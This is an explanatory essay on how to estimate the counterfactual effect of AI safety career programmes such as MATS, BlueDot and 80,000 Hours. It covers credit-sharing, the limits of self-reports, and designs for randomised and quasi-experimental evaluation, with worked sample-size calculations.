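Suppose 20 graduates of a course take AI safety jobs, there is a 60% chance that each would not have done so without the course, and anyone the course redirected gains ten years in the field. If a year of typical safety work counts as one unit, the expected gain is 20 × 0.6 × 10 × 1 = 120 units. If a year in their old careers would have been worth 0.2 units, the expected loss is 20 × 0.6 × 10 × 0.2 = 24 units, which leaves a net gain of 96. The 60% applies to the loss as well as the gain because a graduate who would have moved without the course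 would have left the old career anyway.

Evaluators get these numbers in very different ways:

| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People who moved | Observed in public profiles, employers' websites or surveys |
| Chance of not moving otherwise | Reported by the person, sometimes adjusted by an evaluator |
| Years gained | Partly observed (the start date), partly reported (when they would have started otherwise), partly forecast (how long they will stay) |
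| Value per year | Judged by an evaluator |
| Value of the alternative | The person reports the alternative, and an evaluator judges its value |

Outsiders can check only the first term with any confidence, and errors in the other terms multiply. If an evaluator sets the chance, the years and the value per year each 50% too high, the result before the subtraction is about 3.4 times what it should be.

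The subtraction can matter a great deal. One former fellow told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, but were less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better. If what they would have done instead was equally valuable, redirecting them achieved nothing.

### Redirection and acceleration

"Years gained" could be a whole career for someone who would never have entered AI safety, but only the length of the delay for someone who would have entered later. BlueDot's 2022 course had 20 entrants who were probably redirected and 85 who were probably accelerated. If, to use invented durations, the 20 each gain ten years and the 85 each gain six months, the course added 200 person-years through redirection (20 × 10) and 42.5 through acceleration (85 × 0.5). Fewer than a fifth of the people then account for more than four-fifths of the total.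 An evaluator who treated all 105 as redirected would get 1,050 person-years instead of 242.5.

The balance depends heavily on the durations:

| Assumption | 20 redirected | 85 accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years and six months | 200 | 42.5 |
| Only work in the next five years matters | 100 | 42.5 |
| Acceleration of two years | 200 | 170 |
| Acceleration of four years | 200 | 340 |

The two groups contribute equally if the acceleration is about 2.4 years. That is within the range given in 2018 by someone from 80,000 Hours, who wrote that the organisation mostly modelled its impact as bringing a career change forward by six months to four years.

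People leaving the field reduce both totals, but the total for accelerated people falls by a larger share. Suppose a tenth of those still in the field leave at the end of each year, and the evaluator counts only the next ten years. The redirected people then work 6.5 years each on average, or 130 person-years together. Someone who enters six months sooner gains an extra half-year at the end of their time in the field. Only 39% of entrants last into the tenth year, so the 85 accelerated people gain about 16 person-years instead of 42.5. If people burn out and leave after a fixed number of years, entering sooner adds no working time but moves the same work earlier, which is still valuable if safety research is more useful now than later.

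People also learn while they wait. One MATS alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, and another would probably have spent more time learning to code. Suppose nobody leaves early and the six months outside the field would have made each of the 85 people 2% more productive for the rest of the ten years. Each would then have done the equivalent of 9.69 years of work (9.5 × 1.02), so entering at once gains only 0.31 years per person, or 26 person-years in total. If they became 5% more productive, the gain would fall to about 2 person-years.

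Evaluators can also understate the effect by labelling people "accelerated", because those people would probably, but not certainly, have entered anyway. If each of the 85 had a 10% chance of never entering, the expected gain per person is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 years. The total is then 123 person-years, nearly three times the original 42.5, and most of it comes from the small chance of redirection. It would therefore be better to ask everyone how likely it is that they would never have entered, and when they would have entered if they had, than to sort them into two groups.

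MATS's 2024 alumni survey came close to this. For each type of outcome, such as publications, alumni could say that no version would have happened without MATS, or that MATS had sped it up by more or less than six months. One alumnus who had organised two conferences chose "probably no version", "less than six months" and "more than six months". The last two answers can't both be true of the same conference. The first is compatible with either of them if the alumnus meant that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and that any that did would have happened later.

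### Do people know what they would have done otherwise?

Economists have tested such answers using randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets into a programme and the people left out show what happens without it. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*) used trials of three American employment programmes to estimate how much different kinds of participants had gained. They then checked whether those who had gained more were also more likely to credit the programme. They found essentially no relationship in two of the three programmes.

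One of the two was a national job training programme, which asked participants whether it had helped them get a job or do better at work. The figures below come from slides by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*:

| Group | Said it helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 |
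| Young men | 67% | −$777 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 |

Only adult women had an estimated benefit clearly different from zero, yet they were less likely than either group of young people to say that the programme had helped.

Smith and colleagues think that people find it hard to imagine what would have happened without the training and rely on easier evidence, such as whether they have a job now, whether they earn more than before and how intensive the training was. A former MATS fellow could easily do the same, concluding that the fellowship made the difference because it was long and demanding and they now have a good job that they didn't have before. All of this would also be true of a fellow who would have got the job anyway.

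Memory makes the problem worse. In a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross, some people took a study skills course that didn't work. They still reported improving, because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. A safety researcher might similarly remember being less interested in AI before a fellowship than their application shows. Gratitude probably also leads people to overstate a fellowship's effect.

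People also don't know how else they would have found AI safety. Someone who discovered it through a podcast in March can't know that a colleague would have sent them an article about it in June, so they may give the podcast too much credit. Some people must give media too little credit, since people forget videos that influenced them and may like to think they chose their careers independently.

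Asking people for a probability doesn't necessarily make their counterfactual judgements more accurate. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) surveyed entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. Winners estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm if they had lost, and how large it would be. They overestimated how much winning had helped, and participants' answers couldn't be used to identify which groups had benefited most. This is a concern for measures such as 80,000 Hours' 30% threshold, which relies on a similar judgement.

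The best evidence for these answers comes from studies with more specific questions. The third programme that Smith and colleagues examined was a welfare scheme in Connecticut that limited how long people could receive benefits. Participants were asked whether they had gone to work sooner than they would have otherwise, and their answers were modestly related to the measured effects. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wording helped, though they acknowledge that the programme and its participants also differed from those in the other two cases. If they are right, people may be better at judging whether something sped up a specific event than whether it "helped".

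People may also be better at judging a programme's effect on others than on themselves. In *A Firm of One's Own*, Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2017) studied young women in Nairobi who were offered either help with starting a small business or a cash grant. The women were poor at estimating what they would have done without the programme, but quite good at estimating its average effect on the kind of work people did, once the researchers had corrected for some common biases.

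An AI safety fellowship could use this result, along with a question that Smith and colleagues proposed for job programmes. The fellowship would ask fellows to imagine 100 people just like them whose places were cancelled at the last minute, and to guess how many would be working in AI safety today. If 75% of fellows work in the field and their average guess is 60, the implied effect is 15 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tried this in AI safety, and fellows might know less about people who missed out than the women in Nairobi did.

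Career histories also contain details that an evaluator can check. For example, someone who says they would have gone into finance may have a signed job offer from a bank, while someone who says they had never considered AI safety may have said otherwise on a course application two years earlier. Cotra's interviews about 80,000 Hours suggest that people know more than they report in a short survey. An answer with a named alternative, dates and documents therefore deserves much more weight than a ticked box.

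### When two organisations claim the same career

Even if people answered accurately, several organisations that helped the same person could each claim credit. In its 2020 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism rated how much groups it had funded had probably changed what 86 of their members did. It rated the effect weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3. One of the strong cases was a technical researcher whose group retreat had led to workshops and then to coaching from 80,000 Hours, which could have counted the same person. Someone who finds MATS on the 80,000 Hours job board can also appear in both organisations' results.

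Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, gave an example of how this could mislead donors. Four organisations each spend $500 on the same person, who then gives $1,000 to charity. Each one reports that it doubled its money, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The person from 80,000 Hours replied that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change, so claims would seldom add up to more than 100%. At 30% each, four organisations would be enough. (This exchange also took place before Cotra found that 80,000 Hours had been claiming too much.)

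Two organisations can claim too much between them even if neither was indispensable. Here are some invented chances that a person enters AI safety:

| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| No media | 5% | 20% |
| Media | 10% | 50% |

For someone who had both the media and the course, removing the media would lower the chance from 50% to 20%, so the media's effect is 30 percentage points. Removing the course would lower it to 10%, so the course's effect is 40 points. These effects add up to 70 points, but removing both would lower the chance by only 45 points, from 50% to 5%. Alone, the media adds 5 points and the course adds 15. The other 25 points arise only when someone has both, and adding the two effects counts those 25 points twice.

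Both organisations' claims are still true. As *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains, each claim compares the real world with a different alternative, in which only that organisation's own contribution (the media or the course) is missing. The mistake is adding the claims together.

A Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the joint gain so that the shares do add up. To calculate it, an evaluator works out what each source adds in every possible order and takes the average:

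| Order | Media adds | Course adds |
|---|---|---|
| Media first | 5 | 40 |
| Course first | 30 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17.5 | 27.5 |

The shares add up to 45. With two sources, this amounts to giving each what it would achieve alone and splitting the other 25 points equally.

An organisation will rarely know all four chances. It might observe that half of the people who used both sources entered the field, but people who used only one may differ from them in other ways, and it will usually have no records of those who used neither.

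### Which number a funder should use

The right number depends on what the funder can change. Suppose the media and the course each cost $250,000 to provide for 100 people, and the funder values each additional person in AI safety at $10,000.

| Decision | Additional people | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for media when the course will run anyway | 30 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Pay for the course when the media will exist anyway | 40 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
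| Pay for media when there will be no course | 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Pay for the course when there will be no media | 15 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Pay for both when neither would exist otherwise | 45 | $450,000 | $500,000 |

A small donor who is sure the course will run should fund the media. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving might have to pay for both, and in that case it should fund neither, even though each looks like a good investment if the funder assumes the other will happen anyway.

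The large funder would decide badly if it relied on Shapley values here. They assign 17.5 people, worth $175,000, to the media and 27.5, worth $275,000, to the course, so the course seems worth its $250,000 cost while the media doesn't seem worth funding. But if the funder pays only for the course, it gets 15 people, worth $150,000. It could find this out by recalculating the course's value without the media, but that calculation is the ordinary counterfactual.

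People on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about counterfactual credit since at least 2018. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that counterfactuals give strange results when several parties are involved and that Shapley values do better. The main practical argument is about coordination. For example, two donors might each have $1,000. One project needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while two smaller projects need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. A donor who expects the other to support the large project can add 15 units by supporting it too, or 10 by funding a smaller one. If both reason this way, they produce 15 units together instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each would get only 7.5 units of credit for the large project, so both would choose the smaller ones.

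Critics reply that donors who think carefully about counterfactuals would also see the benefit of coordinating. And if one donor has already paid $1,000 towards the large project and can't get it back, the other should complete it, because this adds 15 units instead of 10. A donor who counted only half of the 15 would make the wrong choice. Defenders of Shapley values answer that a payment already made should be treated as fixed, and that credit should be divided only among people who are still deciding. That seems right, but then the second donor's Shapley value is the full 15 units, the same as their counterfactual impact.

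*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives a more extreme example, in which an action costing $2 decides whether a project worth $1 billion succeeds. Someone who took a billionth of the credit would value the action at $1 and so not take it. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already rejected the idea that each person is responsible for a fixed share of the total, and argued for looking at the difference an action makes. But Parfit also thought that an act which makes no difference by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

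This second point matters when sources duplicate each other. Suppose the chance of entering the field is 10% with no podcast and 40% with one podcast or two. Closing either podcast alone changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, but closing both lowers the chance by 30 percentage points. Shapley values credit each podcast with 15 points. This seems a fairer way to recognise their work, and it shows a funder that the pair matters. But it is the wrong number for deciding whether to close one of them, since that would save money without lowering the chance.

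Shapley values also depend on how many organisations there are, as Sempere (2020) acknowledges in *Shapley Values II*. If the course provider in the earlier example split into an admissions charity and a teaching charity, neither of which could achieve anything without the other, their combined share would rise from 27.5 to 31.7 points. The media's share would fall from 17.5 to 13.3, even though nothing had changed for students. If funders paid according to Shapley values, organisations would have a reason to split up.

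One participant in the 2018 discussion preferred to avoid the idea of credit. This person had asked groups that campaign for new policies how much credit they deserved for a change, but answers such as 40% were hard to interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without the groups worked better. The same approach suits careers, because it gives the number of years gained, which is used in the formula.

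Organisations that want to publish totals can still agree on a rule in advance. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Under its guidance for 2025, it and its partners credit themselves with a fixed $10,000 for the work that causes each pledge. A similar agreement between 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS would stop one researcher from counting as three successes. A funder deciding whether to close one of the three would still have to estimate how many people would reach the field through the other two.

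## Comparison groups and experiments that could measure the effect

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety checked what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their own effects. The list included BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on research projects. The specialist used AI to search for the figures, checked each one on the programme's own pages and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum:

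| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Most of these programmes score their applicants, keep their contact details and reject the large majority, so they already know who nearly got in. The post proposes comparing these near misses with the people who only just got in, by checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Publications would be a second measure. Researchers could look up both online, without running a survey or changing the cohorts.

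Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never shared the results. Kidd didn't say whether those investigations had a comparison group, so such a study may have been run, though none appears to have been published. Several readers with experience in global health were surprised at how weak the published evidence was. Another reader thought the programmes obviously worked and that the money would do more good if spent on improving them. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded by publishing an impact assessment and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. By early December 2026, no AI safety programme appeared to have announced a randomised trial.

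AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research for an outside assessment. Arb surveyed participants, looked up the careers of 101 of them before and after the camp, and judged which ones would have become safety researchers anyway. Its lowest estimate was that 1.6% of participants (4 of 249) became safety researchers because of the camp, assuming that nobody who ignored the survey did. Arb thought 7.9% was more reasonable and predicted 5–10% for future camps. The highest of these figures is about six times the lowest, and a comparison group would have replaced much of the guesswork.

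### The gap between participants and everyone else

Let P₁ be the share of participants who later work in AI safety, and R the share of some comparison group who do. P₀ is the share of the same participants who would have done so without the programme. Then:

P₁ − R = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₀ − R)

The first bracket is the programme's effect. The second is selection, meaning how much the two groups would have differed if the programme had never run.

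Suppose 60% of fellows and 25% of rejected applicants end up in the field, a gap of 35 percentage points. If 50% of the fellows would have done so without the programme, its effect is 10 points and selection accounts for the other 25. If only 30% would have, the effect is 30 points and selection accounts for 5. The records would look identical in both cases, because nobody can observe how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme. A good comparison group is one that enters the field at about the rate the fellows would have without the programme.

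### Rejected applicants and admission scores

The cheapest option is to follow up everyone a programme rejected. BlueDot could do this for the 108 applicants to its 2022 course who didn't get an offer. One reader of the 2026 post suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. A programme would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis, since it collected their details to choose participants, not for research. Whoever classifies the applicants' careers shouldn't know who got in, and time on the fellowship shouldn't count as work in the field.

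The result applies to the programme's participants as a whole, but it includes the full effect of how they were selected. This usually makes a programme look better than it is, because programmes try to admit the people most likely to succeed. It would therefore be a bad sign if a fellowship's alumni did no better than the people it turned down. A course can also look worse than it is if it turns people away because they are already well established.

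Adjusting statistically for applicants' qualifications would remove some of the selection bias, but probably not all of it. When MATS used fellows' applications to predict mentors' ratings of them, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Other qualities that make a good fellow are missing from the data, and the people who chose the fellows may have noticed some of them.

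The 2026 post recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it. Researchers have used this design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. Suppose a course admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and 35% of applicants who scored 65 to 69 later work in AI safety, compared with 50% of those who scored 70 to 74. If the share rises by about one percentage point per mark on both sides of the threshold, the difference in scores explains 5 of the 15 points. The other 10 points are a jump at the threshold, and the course is the obvious cause.

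This estimate holds only for people near the threshold. It is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. The design fails if staff raise favoured applicants' scores to get them over the threshold, or if the score also determines something else, such as an invitation to a conference. It also needs consistent scoring. A reader who had managed technical hiring in industry described a panel whose members used the same labels for different qualities, and this didn't show in the final scores.

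The design would be harder to apply at MATS than the post suggests. MATS's summer 2026 score decided who could apply to mentors, not who got a place. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. Scoring just above the cutoff therefore made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission, and a study can't measure a fellowship's effect by comparing two groups who both missed it.

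Other applicants advanced without the required score, including 14 with top marks in a programming test and 133 whom an AI system had recommended to particular mentors. Researchers can account for these exceptions if they know about them. For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of admission from 10% to 60% and the chance of later working in AI safety by 5 percentage points, then admission raises the chance of working in AI safety by 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points for the people whose admission depended on the threshold.

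In the recorded scores, the 892 applicants in the largest track who didn't advance averaged 1.78, but the 14 lowest-scoring people who did advance averaged 0.06. Some missing scores may have been recorded as zeros. Until somebody explains this, the more promising comparison at MATS is between the last people each mentor accepted and the first people the same mentor put on the waiting list. Those waiting lists had 63 people in summer 2026.

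### Lotteries, waiting lists and offers of advice

In a lottery, winners and losers differ at the outset only by chance. Staff would admit the clearly outstanding applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw names for the remaining places. The estimate would then apply to the people in the draw. It would be biased if staff gave places to losers they liked, or if the study lost touch with more losers than winners.

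MATS could reasonably argue for a lottery, since it concluded in its own analysis that selecting from applications is "fundamentally noisy". The 2026 post also cites ratings collected by the researcher LawrenceC, in which a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two people who did best had originally seemed below average.

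Some readers still thought it unfair that a strong applicant could lose a place by chance. One suggested giving those applicants a certificate showing that they had met the required standard. This would change what the trial measures, because part of a fellowship's value is that employers take it as evidence that someone is good, and the certificate would provide some of that value too. The remaining difference between fellows and those who missed out would be closer to the effect of the training, mentoring and contacts.

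In a waiting-list design, everyone gets a place, but people are randomly assigned to start now or in, say, six months. This suits BlueDot, which runs its courses many times a year. The design can measure the effect only until the second group starts, so it is much better at detecting acceleration than redirection. The estimate applies to people who are willing to wait, and it will be too high if a guaranteed place leads people in the later group to stop looking for other ways into the field while they wait.

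80,000 Hours could test its advising by offering calls to suitable applicants at random. *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* reports that 76% of the people 80,000 Hours advised said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. If 50% of similar people who didn't get a call would have said the same, the calls changed the plans of only about 26 in every 100 people advised. In 2024 the service had about seven applications for every call, so it may well have more suitable applicants than its advisers can speak to. If advisers found 1,200 suitable applicants and had time for 600, they could choose the 600 at random.

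The analysis would have to include everyone who was offered a call, because people who book one are probably keener than people who don't. If 90% of the offered group took the call and nobody else did, dividing the difference between the groups by 0.9 would give the effect on those who took it.

People who don't get a call could still get advice elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI* directs visitors who aren't sure they qualify to an AI adviser that requires no application. A trial conducted now would therefore measure how much talking to a person adds to the AI adviser and the website. That question is narrower, but answering it would help an organisation decide how many advisers to hire.

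Another suggestion, from a discussion of career advice in effective altruism, was for two advice services to exchange some of their applicants at random. Every applicant would still get a call. But if both groups did equally well, the comparison wouldn't show whether both services had helped or neither had.

A perfectly run lottery can also mislead a funder if winners and losers compete for the same jobs. Suppose 200 applicants are competing for 60 jobs, and a fellowship takes 100 of them at random. The fellows get 40 of the jobs and the others get 20. The trial would show an effect of 20 percentage points, although 60 people would have been hired with or without the fellowship. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to ask employers. The 2026 post suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else they were considering and what they would have done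 if this person hadn't applied.

### How many people a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as working in AI safety, this formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the rate without the programme, p₂ is the rate with it, and p is the average of the two. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real effect of the stated size 80% of the time.

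To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, p is 0.25. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.612 = 1.200 and the second is 0.84 × 0.608 = 0.511. Their sum squared is 2.93, and dividing by 0.10² gives 293. The same formula gives the other figures:

| Rate without the programme | Rate with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 81 |
| 20% | 30% | 293 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 15 per 10,000 | about 78,000 |
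| 1 per 10,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 | about 784,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A trial of a large course or of the advising service could plausibly reach 293 people per group within a year. MATS makes only about 120 offers in a round, so a trial there would need several rounds unless the effect were very large. A regression discontinuity study needs considerably more people than a lottery to detect the same effect, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score.

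The last row is the sort of change a successful video might cause. A trial would need almost 1.6 million people to distinguish about 78 career moves in one group from 118 in the other. If the researchers heard about only half the moves in each group, they would need twice as many people. Even these rates are optimistic. At the rate of one job per 200,000 viewers in the invented funnel at the start, detecting a 50% increase would take nearly 16 million people per group.

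### Testing media

Courses are easier to test than videos because the provider decides who gets a place and can follow up with everyone who applied. The owner of a YouTube channel can't stop a random half of the audience from watching. Viewers are also much less likely than course applicants to end up in AI safety, which is why the numbers in the table grow so quickly.

Paid advertising and newsletters are easier to test, because somebody chooses who receives them. In a holdout test, the advertiser randomly withholds an advertisement from some of the people who would have seen it. The estimated effect applies to the kind of people that campaign targets, not to those who find a video through friends. It would be too low if many people in the holdout group saw the advertisement on another device or heard about the course from someone who had seen it.

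80,000 Hours could leave a link to a new video out of the newsletter for a random half of its subscribers. The list had about 563,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, which isn't enough to detect a rise from 1 to 1.5 career moves per 10,000 people. But newsletter readers are a keener audience, and if 10 in 10,000 would have moved into AI safety anyway, the list would be more than large enough to detect a rise to 15. However, a single link is very unlikely to raise the rate by half. Withholding the whole newsletter for a year would be a fairer test, but the subscribers who didn't get it would miss a year of issues.

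Websites can also show visitors different versions of a page at random. The Social Mobility Commission (2023) describes a trial on a career-advice platform for young people from disadvantaged backgrounds. One group of pupils saw the usual site, a second also did a five-minute motivational activity, and a third did the activity and received prompts to consider more ambitious courses and jobs. An AI safety website could test its links to courses in the same way, although someone who visits on a phone and then a laptop might see two versions.

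For an ordinary YouTube video, the most practical method is to compare application counts before and after its release. Suppose an AI safety course usually gets 100 applications a week and gets 160 in the week after a video comes out. The extra 60 may be due to the video, but they may also be due to an application deadline, a new AI model in the news or a mention on a popular podcast.

A second series of counts helps rule out some of these explanations. For example, a video about AI should have little effect on applications to BlueDot's biosecurity course. If biosecurity applications rose by 20% in the same week, AI safety applications might have risen from 100 to 120 anyway, so the video probably caused 40 of the 160 received. The estimate covers only people who apply quickly, and it would be wrong if something else affected the AI course alone. An organisation that sponsors several videos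 could strengthen the comparison by choosing the release weeks at random.

Counting applications instead of jobs makes all these tests much easier, because applications are more common and arrive sooner. If 5 in 10,000 viewers normally apply to a course, detecting a rise to 7.5 in 10,000 takes about 157,000 people per group. Detecting the same proportional rise in jobs in the invented funnel takes a hundred times as many. But applications are a good substitute for jobs only if the extra applicants are as likely to enter the field as the usual ones. BlueDot accepted 15% of applicants from Rational Animations and 63% of those from LessWrong, so that assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of four at admission alone. A media test should at least record whether the extra applicants are accepted and finish the course.

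### Two trials in animal advocacy

Animal Advocacy Careers (2021), a charity in a similarly small field, has already run trials like these. It helps people find work that reduces animal suffering, and many of its methods come from effective altruism. It tested a one-hour advising call, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and a nine-week online course, and published its plans for both trials in advance. It invited half the applicants to each service and turned the other half away with an apology.

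| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10% |
| Completed everything | – | 42 |
| Staff time | about 15 weeks | about 10 weeks |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both groups about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact. The analysis included everyone invited who gave usable answers, whether or not they had taken part. People invited to a call reported more career-related actions. For example, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have found a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals. People invited to the course were about 20 percentage points more likely to report a small change in their long-term career plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

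The charity called this tentative evidence that both services worked. Rethink Priorities then reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The services may still have worked, because the trials were too small to reliably detect modest effects. With about 160 people per group and a full set of answers, the course trial could reliably have detected only a rise from 20% to at least about 34%. For the trial of calls, with about 67 people per group, the rise would have had to be from 20% to about 42%.

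Missing answers were a more serious problem than the small numbers. People who received the apology were less likely to complete the second survey, so respondents were no longer randomly split between the two groups. One reader suggested calculating how much difference this could make. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the invited group, 80 reply, and 40 of those 80 have changed jobs. In the other group, 60 reply, and 24 of those 60 have changed jobs. The apparent effect is 10 points (50% minus 40%). But 20 of the invited people may have replied only because they received the service. If all 20 had changed jobs, removing them leaves 20 out of 60, and the effect becomes −7 points. If none of them had, it becomes +27 points.

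The charity also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. It found the results promising but thought the period was probably too short for most people to have acted on their plans. An AI safety trial should also compare jobs on LinkedIn, but wait longer and have the jobs classified by someone who doesn't know which group each person was in.

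The trials couldn't show which service was better, because applicants for calls already knew more about effective altruism than applicants for the course. But they did inform Animal Advocacy Careers' decision to relaunch both services. In its plans for 2021, it had said that the results might lead it to offer calls or an improved course. It also noted that few people had used the services, partly because the experiment had turned away half of the applicants.

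From 2022, Animal Advocacy Careers relied on interviews with people who had taken the course and found a relevant job. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) converts these into an equivalent number of additional top candidates taking an average job in the field, and credits the course with five. Charity Entrepreneurship liked this measure in its roughly 80-hour review, *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers* (2023), but asked for confidence intervals and written rules for judging what would have happened otherwise. So the organisation with the best experimental evidence in this area went back to a measure that shares some weaknesses with those used at 80,000 Hours.

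### Practical objections

Many AI safety cohorts are too small to test separately. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, a technical bootcamp, takes about 30. Programmes could combine their results, as the 2026 post recommends. If ten programmes each admitted a random half of 60 borderline applicants, the admitted and rejected groups would each have 300 people, just enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. The result would be an average across the ten programmes, so a funder couldn't use it to choose between them. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as a job in AI safety.

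Kidd objects to a randomised trial mainly because it would take too long. The most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and influential research, tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, and Kidd thinks there may be only a few years before AGI. One reader thought measuring faster career progress could take three to five years. A retrospective study avoids most of this delay, because people who applied in 2023 and 2024 have already had two or three years to find jobs. It could also measure how long people took to get their first job in the field, which fits Kidd's view that MATS exists mainly to speed up people's careers.

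Rejected applicants often join another programme, which shrinks the measured difference. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of working in AI safety from 20% to 30%, but three in ten rejected applicants find an equally good fellowship elsewhere. The comparison group's rate rises to 23%, and the trial needs about 620 people per group instead of 293. Researchers should record these other programmes but shouldn't exclude the people who joined them, who are probably the most determined. A funder deciding about one fellowship should use the smaller difference, because the other programmes would still exist if that fellowship closed. That difference is little help in estimating what would happen if all the programmes closed.

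Turning away strong applicants is a problem, especially at MATS, where mentors volunteer their time. Kidd worries that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. A lottery among applicants whom a mentor considers about equally good would avoid most of this problem, because the mentor would still have the same number of fellows and would have been willing to take any of them. ML4Good sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, which leaves no surplus of good applicants to randomise. It could instead randomise people just below the standard, if it had spare places, or randomise starting dates.

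Someone from ML4Good also pointed out that three people in a group of 15 often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a study of borderline applicants would leave those three out. When another reader raised a similar point, the 2026 post's author argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for whether they enter the field, but less convincing for what they do once there, since a fellowship might lead someone who would have become a researcher anyway to start an organisation. Such cases are too rare for any realistically sized trial to measure, so detailed interviews will probably remain the best evidence.

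A programme could also run the retrospective comparison privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. This would take very little work if, as one reader thought, an AI model could do most of the analysis from existing application records. Publishing the outcome definitions and the method before anyone looks at the data would make such selective reporting much harder.
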